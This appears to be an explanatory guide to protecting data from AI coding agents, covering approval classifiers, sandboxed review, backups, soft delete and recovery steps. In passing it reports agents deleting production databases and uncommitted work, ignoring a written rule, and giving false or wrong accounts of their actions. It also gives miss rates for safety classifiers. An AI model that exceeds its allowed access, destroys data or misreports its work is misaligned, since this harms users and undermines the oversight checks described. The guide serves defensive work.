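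Anthropic has since improved the classifier in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company it was working with. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the improvements. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so this shows little about how the classifier handles misunderstood requests.

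An independent test found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server-administration tasks in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. Auto mode's classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others.

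Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The test dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover later versions. But it does show that the classifier's 89% on clearly dangerous commands is a poor guide to how it handles vague requests.

People struggle with unclear cases too, even when they read carefully. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes an agent might make in synthetic office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. The person who made the request is usually the best one to ask, since only they know what they meant.

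### A thousand dangerous commands

If an agent issued 1,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's tester study, each arrangement would give these results:

| Who approves | Commands blocked | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 |
| The user | 136 | 864 |
| The second model | 890 | 110 |
| Both, and either can block | 896 | 104 |
| The second model, but the user can override its blocks | 130 | 870 |

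Requiring the user's approval as well as the second model's stops only six more commands. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 95 commands (1,000 × 0.864 × 0.110), but the study's figures imply 104. The difference is small, but a second opinion matters most when the classifier allows a command, and testers blocked only 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked.

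The last row assumes that every blocked command goes to a user as inattentive as the testers. That user would approve most of the commands the model had caught, so the result would be slightly worse than having no second model. A real user who sees only a few prompts, each with a warning, would probably read them more carefully. Still, a harness should make overriding a block harder than approving an ordinary command. The return to manual prompts after repeated blocks also protects data only if the user pays attention.

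More commands would get through if their danger were less obvious. The second model alone would let through 170 of 1,000 commands at the 17% miss rate, and 703 at the 70.3% rate from Ji and colleagues' test.

Two reviewers often make the same mistake because they read the same text. A user and a model may both take a vague request as permission, or both assume that a variable named `staging_url` holds a staging address when it holds a production one. Authority Separation still counts the user and the model as two participants.

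*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects in which the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`. The command deletes only the `build` folder in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in the other. Adding reviewers would not help them distinguish the two cases if they saw only the command, because it is identical in both.

Their system, Caper, gives the reviewer more information:

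1. It saves the state of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

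Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task had a harmless version that used the same command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1% of those. On a broader set of 682 tasks, which also included leaks and other harms, the harm rates were 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's own version.

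Caper can't preview a deletion on someone else's server. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume would have appeared in Caper's report only as a failed connection. For databases and cloud services, the reviewer has to find out from the service what the command would delete.

### Choosing a reviewer for each command

The person responsible for an agent can go through the access inventory and assign each kind of command to a reviewer:

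1. Remove any access that the task never needs, so that nobody has to judge its use.
2. Let actions run without review if everything they can reach is disposable or easy to restore.
3. Send actions to a second model if they could do moderate harm, or if they are too numerous for a person to read.
4. Reserve actions for a person if they would destroy data that is hard to replace, and have the second model check them first.

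For Ana's seed company, the result might be:

| Command | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests in the container | Nobody | The container holds only copies |
| Edit committed source code | Nobody | Git can restore it |
| Rebuild the staging database | Second model | A script can restore it, but the address could be wrong |
| Delete files in a shared temporary folder | Second model | Some may belong to another program |
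| Delete customer records in production | Second model, then Ana | Restoring them takes effort and may lose recent changes |
| Delete production backups | Not available to the agent | No task requires it |

Some of Anthropic's customers limit their use of auto mode for risky work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who use auto mode but block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. These accounts come from Anthropic's marketing, but the Gusto engineer's practice matches Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand.

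Ana could put part of her table into `~/.claude/settings.json`, her personal settings file for Claude Code:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy*)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npx prisma migrate*)"]
  },
  "autoMode": {
    "classifyAllShell": true,
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never delete the production backups"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `deny` rule blocks Terraform's command for removing cloud systems, and the `ask` rule requires Ana's approval for Prisma migrations. With `classifyAllShell`, the classifier also reviews shell commands that one of her allow rules would otherwise approve. The entries under `hard_deny` are instructions to the classifier that no request from Ana can override. Leaving out `"$defaults"` would discard the built-in rules in that list.

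These settings have gaps. Anthropic notes that an ask rule for `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing in another folder. The `hard_deny` entry also works only if the classifier recognises the deletion.

For production data, a more dependable method is to keep the token in a separate program, as with the domain changes, and have that program require Ana's approval before each deletion. She has to give it through a channel the agent can't use, such as a separate login on her phone.

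### What the prompt should show

Suppose Ana asks the agent to remove customers who signed up but never ordered anything. The agent proposes:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2025-01-01';`

This is the wrong condition. It deletes customers who last ordered before 2025 and keeps those who never ordered, because their `last_order` field is empty. Ana could easily miss the mistake if she saw only the command. A better prompt would also show her these facts:

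| | |
|---|---|
| **Request** | Remove customers who never ordered |
| **Target** | Table `customers` in `shop_production` |
| **Environment** | Production |
| **Amount** | 3,412 of 5,120 customers, and 9,870 orders linked to them |
| **Reversibility** | Only from last night's backup |

The line for the amount exposes the error, since customers who never ordered can't have 9,870 orders.

The program that shows the prompt should get these facts from the database, not from the agent. It can query the server to find out which database it is connected to, and it can count the matching rows before deleting any. A prompt that repeated the PocketOS agent's wrong guess about staging would have misled the user too. If the program can't determine a fact, it should show "unknown" and treat the deletion as irreversible.

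An approval should apply only to the exact command shown and lapse if the command or its target changes. The prompt for a destructive command shouldn't include a "don't ask again" button, and an unanswered prompt should count as a refusal.

The number of prompts matters as much as their wording. If Ana has to answer 50 in a session, she should have a second model review the harmless commands or run them in a sandbox. A larger company can also check whether its staff still read the prompts. Like Anthropic's vendor, it can occasionally replace a prompt with a dangerous command that will never run, then count how many people refuse it. If most people approve it, the company shouldn't rely on those prompts to protect production data.

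## Making deletion reversible and recovering lost data

Reviewers miss some dangerous commands, and an agent can delete the wrong records using permissions its task requires. The damage then depends on whether anyone can undo the deletion. Version control, snapshots, soft delete, deletion locks and separate backups protect against different losses, and some fail because the agent can delete the saved copies too.

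### Version control and snapshots

Git keeps every committed version of a file, so a bad edit to committed code is easy to reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that Git doesn't cover uncommitted work, files outside the project, or files it is set to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete. In one report, Claude Code ran a recursive deletion from the top of a project instead of its build folder and destroyed `.git`, including at least 76 commits that the user had not yet sent to a server. In another, it ignored a written rule and ran `git stash drop`, which erased three days of work that the user had set aside.

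Claude Code also saves checkpoints that the user can rewind to, but they cover only edits made with its own file tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands, so it would not restore anything that Ana's agent deleted with `rm`.

A snapshot of a disk includes uncommitted and ignored files too, but restoring the whole disk also discards whatever the user and other programs have written since the snapshot. Many systems store snapshots with the data they protect. For example, Railway keeps daily snapshots of a volume for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, but wiping the volume deletes them all, according to Railway's *Backups*.

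Point-in-time recovery is a finer method for databases. The server continuously archives every change, so an administrator can rebuild the database as it was at any moment, such as the minute before a bad migration. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a version that covers about the last four weeks. It can't restore anything from before the customer switched it on, and Railway doesn't assume it would survive the deletion of the volume or project.

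Replicated data still needs these safeguards. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its book on running large online services, explains that a mistaken deletion spreads to every synchronised copy, probably before anyone can isolate it. Kyoto University's mirror lost files this way.

### Soft delete and deletion locks

Google protects data with three layers of defence. The first is soft delete, which hides data for a set period before erasing it. The second is backups, and the third is regular checks for damaged data. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common soft-delete periods, and says that users or staff notice most problems within 60 days.

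Soft delete can also save data that no snapshot contains. In November 2025, Amazon extended its Recycle Bin to whole volumes. According to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), a customer who recovers a deleted volume keeps everything written since the last snapshot.

However, soft delete works only at the level where someone has built it. If a hosting company delays deleting volumes and an agent runs `DELETE FROM orders;`, the volume survives but the orders are gone. To prevent this, the shop's software would have to mark orders as deleted instead of removing them, and the agent's credential would have to not allow it to remove them directly. A bin also doesn't protect a file from being overwritten unless the system keeps older versions.

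A deletion lock makes the system refuse to delete a backup before a set date. AWS offers two kinds for its backup vaults. In governance mode, anyone with sufficient rights can remove the lock, so an agent that finds an administrator's credential can remove it too. In compliance mode, the administrator has a grace period of at least three days to change the settings. After that, no user can remove the lock while the vault contains backups, and neither can AWS. This command creates a compliance lock:

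```bash
aws backup put-backup-vault-lock-configuration \
  --backup-vault-name shop-backups \
  --changeable-for-days 3 \
  --min-retention-days 30
```

The option `--changeable-for-days` sets the grace period. If the administrator leaves it out, AWS creates the weaker governance lock instead.

A compliance lock protects backups by preventing early deletion, which is also its main disadvantage. A backup saved with unlimited retention stays in the vault indefinitely, and the company has to keep paying to store it. A company that has to erase a customer's personal data on request can't remove it from a locked backup early. The one exception is that if the company closes its AWS account, Amazon keeps the backups for 90 days and then deletes them.

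A lock also can't restore data that was already missing when the backup was made. If an agent empties a table and nobody notices, the next backup will contain the empty table.

### Backups under another identity

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, deals with attackers who destroy backups before demanding a ransom, but an agent with a broad token can also delete them by mistake. One option in the guidance is for the backup service to refuse every destructive request from the customer's accounts, including those of administrators and backup programs. The customer must authorise any exception through a separate channel agreed beforehand, such as a telephone call with a passphrase.

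Two other NCSC recommendations fit agents well. The first is that a service should keep backups for a fixed time rather than keep a fixed number of them. If it keeps only the latest ten, a script caught in a loop could replace every good copy by making ten bad ones. The second is to protect the encryption key, because an agent could make the backups unreadable by deleting the key alone.

For a small company, the simplest arrangement is a regular export to a second provider. The program that uploads it should have a credential that can add files but can't delete or overwrite them, and the agent should have no credential there. Larger AWS customers can use the *Logically air-gapped vault*, which holds locked copies that they can share with another account for recovery. NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* recommends keeping at least one backup disconnected at any given time, so that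 a single incident can't affect every copy.

Separating backups from the original data is easy to get wrong. Railway recommends a scheduled program that exports the database to storage outside the volume, and says that only such exports survive the deletion of a project. But its worked example tells the customer to create the storage in the same project, so a token valid for the whole account might be able to delete both. Railway also mentions storage with another company, which is safer.

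### Railway's 48-hour window

Before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost data because Railway delayed deletions made on its website but not those made through its API. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that two volumes attached to the same folder were preventing a database from starting. On 13 April, the customer used the API to delete one of them and chose the production volume by mistake. The post does not mention an agent.

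A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the volume had been deleted on the website, Railway would have queued the deletion and emailed a link to cancel it. Railway's API documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, did state that deletion was permanent, as a copy from the next day confirms. But that warning doesn't help someone who hasn't read it or has chosen the wrong volume.

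The agent at PocketOS used the same API operation 11 days later. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to the API, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) names the incident as the reason. The change required nothing from customers, and it works whether the request comes from an agent, a script or a person.

Customers still have to know how to recover their data during the window. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which someone accidentally deleted the volume of a development database and noticed while it could still be recovered. The customer tried to attach the volume to another service, but couldn't open its files and lost the data. Railway's support bot explained afterwards that a volume awaiting deletion is frozen and has to be recovered through the link emailed to the workspace's administrators.

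*Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes the opposite confusion. Railway's tools reported that the deletion had succeeded, but the volume was still there, so the user assumed it had failed and tried again. The success message did not mention the 48-hour delay. Railway's website also doesn't show volumes that aren't attached to a service, so users can't cancel their deletion there. An agent that reads the same message could also wrongly conclude that the deletion failed and look for a more forceful method.

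### How much a deletion costs

Suppose Ana's shop receives one order an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes the production database at 18:00 on Friday 16 October. The company has four copies:

| Copy | Made | Age at the deletion | Can the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly snapshot at the hosting company | Friday, 17:00 | 1 hour | Yes |
| Nightly backup at the hosting company | Friday, 02:00 | 16 hours | Yes |
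| Weekly export to another provider | Sunday 11 October, 18:00 | 5 days | No |
| Monthly export on an unplugged disk | 1 October, 18:00 | 15 days | No |

If the agent deletes only the database, Ana restores the hourly snapshot and loses one order. If it deletes everything it can access, she has to restore the weekly export and loses 120 orders. Without that export, she would lose 360.

The maximum loss is therefore the age of the newest good copy that the agent can't reach. Taking snapshots every ten minutes would leave it at 120, but sending the nightly backup to the other provider would reduce it to 16.

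Now suppose the hosting company also has a 48-hour undo window, which ends at 18:00 on Sunday. If a customer complains on Saturday at 10:00, Ana can cancel the deletion and recover every order placed before it. She loses only the sales the shop couldn't make in the 16 hours after the deletion. If nobody looks until Monday at 09:00, she is 15 hours too late, and the company has only its older copies. PocketOS also lost its database on a Friday. A seven-day window would cover a weekend and most public holidays.

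A short recovery window can be enough if an alert reaches someone in time. NCSC recommends alerts for mass deletions, for backups that stop, and for changes to how long backups are kept. These alerts should reach people even if the company's own systems are down. Ana might send them to two colleagues' phones, because an email to a shared address may go unread until Monday.

Google Cloud advises customers to set a retention window long enough to both notice the loss and complete the restore. Its *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a restore rate of about ten million files an hour, so a billion files would take around four days.

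Small losses are harder to recover from when nobody notices them for weeks. If a faulty script removes a few old customer records and Ana notices 40 days later, every daily and weekly snapshot still kept under Railway's schedule dates from after the loss, so only a monthly one can contain the missing records. She has to copy those records into the current database, because restoring the whole snapshot would discard more than 40 days of orders. In a review of 19 recovery efforts, Google found that the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks or months later.

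Users of agents sometimes notice harm late too. Zhong and colleagues found that users discovered the harm only later in 10% of the reports with information on discovery, and never in another 8%, which mostly involved stolen credentials.

### YoloFS: holding changes until the user accepts them

Backups help after a loss. For files on the agent's own computer, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files. It sits between the agent's shell commands and the disk:

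1. **The agent runs a command.** Before each change, YoloFS leaves the original file alone and records the new version separately. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent. The agent sees the changed version of the disk, so its next command works normally.
2. **YoloFS asks about sensitive paths.** By default, if a command tries to open something in the user's home directory, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the program and whether it wants to read or write. The user can answer once or make the answer a rule for that path. No answer counts as a refusal.
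3. **YoloFS takes a snapshot.** After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. **The agent can go back.** If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
5. **The user decides.** At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes or alter the rules.

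When Ana's agent runs `cd build; rm -rf *` in the wrong folder, YoloFS reports that the command deleted her source code, and the agent can restore it immediately. If the agent doesn't, Ana still has the originals until she commits the changes.

Asking about paths avoids the main weakness of command filters, because a rule that protects `/home/ana/photos` applies whether the agent uses `rm`, Python or an unfamiliar program. The user's answer also covers only the path shown, which avoids overly broad approvals such as Codex's "don't ask again" for `sed -i`.

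YoloFS keeps a snapshot for every command without slowing the disk, because it stores the history in a separate log that it doesn't have to search during normal work. In a test on the Linux source code, it was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

### Two tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on the 11 tasks with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code had let the damage happen in ten of them. With it, the agent undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. In one task, a style checker deleted two files. The agent couldn't read the source code of the checker, which was a compiled program, but it found the deletions "unusual for a linting tool" and undid them.

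In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent considered this normal. In another, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and in the third, a repair tool reset the settings. The changes remained uncommitted, so a user could still have rejected them.

Zhong and colleagues count this as protecting the real files in all 11 tasks. But no real user reviewed the three remaining sets of changes. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and some people would surely also commit a harmful change at the end of a long session, though they would at least see a list of deleted files, which most approval prompts don't show.

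The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. Building a large program can alter thousands of files, and an agent or a user would find it much harder to spot one wrong deletion among them. The sample is also too small to support a general success rate.

In the second test, on the 112 simple file tasks, the researchers counted each time the user had to respond before the agent could continue:

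| Configuration | Tasks completed | User responses per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without making it less successful. It needed no responses for changes to files inside the project, since the user could undo them later. However, the count of interruptions leaves out the final review, and a program answered the prompts, always choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" where it could. The test therefore measures convenience but doesn't show how well people answer the prompts.

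Both tests used models from early 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Newer models may notice more of the hidden damage, with or without YoloFS. The researchers ran YoloFS with only one model, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that model's caution.

No file system can reverse every effect of an agent's actions. Once an agent has sent a password to an attacker, the leak can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing a sensitive read. YoloFS also can't withdraw an email or restore a row in a remote database. It could not have undone the deletion at PocketOS, but it might have interrupted the agent earlier by asking before the agent opened the file with the token, if that file was in the home directory and outside the project.

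### Why the agent's account is poor evidence

After a loss, the agent is the most convenient source of information about what happened, but it is often wrong. Among cases in the 290 reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%.

An agent may not realize it has deleted a file because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Zhong and colleagues describe the false accounts as lies, but a model that gives a plausible answer without checking would produce the same results, and the reports don't show which happened.

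An agent's wrong account of the state of the files can make the loss worse. One agent deleted a user's uncommitted files, presented old versions as the recovered work, then deleted everything again. The agent that destroyed the 76 commits later discarded all the code while trying to recover it. In a third case, an agent copied legal documents from an iCloud folder and deleted the originals, but the copies were empty placeholders for files stored online, so 110 documents were lost.

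Agents can also be too pessimistic about recovery. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. An agent's report can be prompt and correct, as it was after the Supabase deletion, so it is worth reading as a list of things to check. The evidence is in the harness's record of commands, the provider's logs and the surviving data.

### What to do after a deletion

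Users could not fully recover their data in 40% of the reports with a known outcome. The first few minutes can affect which group a case falls into, and a person should take these steps, not the agent:

1. **Stop the agent.** Close the harness and any programs it started, including helper agents. Interrupting one command and continuing the session is not enough. In one report, the shell lost track of its current folder after an interruption, and the agent's next `rm -rf *` ran in the main project folder. Save the session's record before closing anything that might erase it.
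2. **Revoke its credentials.** Include every token the agent could have read, not only those it was meant to use. Keep one administrator login that works from another machine, because the recovery will need it.
3. **Stop writes to the disk.** A deleted file's contents often remain until the computer reuses the space, so continued work can destroy them. Shut down the computer or disconnect the disk, and never install recovery software on it. Many solid-state disks clear deleted data within minutes, which makes this kind of recovery unreliable. For a database, pause the application. In both cases, also pause any synchronisation or cleanup job that could spread the deletion or remove old backups.
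4. **Contact the provider.** Give the exact name or ID of the lost resource and the time of the deletion, with its time zone. Look for an undo link in the administrators' email. Ask separately about deleted items, customer backups and the provider's own disaster copies. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster copies even for customers who have set up no backups, yet the employee who answered antjanlaban mentioned none.
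5. **Restore to a separate place.** The damaged system may contain recent data that no backup has. Railway's restore attaches a new volume and keeps the old one, and its point-in-time recovery creates a second database beside the first. A customer should keep the old volume until the work is finished, partly because it also holds any backups newer than the restored one.
6. **Verify, then switch over.** Compare the number of rows in each table with the last known figures, open some recent records, and check that linked records still match. Then add whatever is missing from payment records, emails or the damaged system.

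If the agent may have leaked a secret, the only remedy is to revoke that secret, and this has to happen before any attempt to restore files. For ordinary documents, the version history in a file-syncing service is worth checking early. William Baude recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox this way.

### Rehearsing a restore

GitLab discovered during its outage that its daily exports were empty. Rehearsing a restore would have revealed this earlier. Railway recommends restoring an export into a temporary database, comparing it with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the export was. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a test by whether the data is intact, how long recovery takes and how much recent data is missing.

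If Ana's restore takes 50 minutes from an export that is 16 hours old, the company knows it could be closed for about an hour and lose 16 orders. It can then decide whether to pay for more frequent exports.

Railway's example creates a temporary database on the production server and ends with a command that deletes that database. A wrong name in that command would delete the real database, so a separate server is safer. The example's comparison also uses PostgreSQL's running estimates of table sizes, whereas `SELECT count(*)` is slower but exact.

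The rehearsal should simulate the aftermath of a bad incident, with Ana's laptop switched off and the usual credentials revoked. If the only password for the backup provider is on that laptop, the company will find out before a real incident. Someone other than Ana should run the rehearsal, following written instructions.

Google recommends automating restore tests and running them continuously, with an alert when one fails, because a recovery process that worked last month may since have broken. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data, and Google's engineers had to restore it from tape. Because they had simulated such a restore many times, they could estimate how long it would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and finished the last accounts within several hours of that time.
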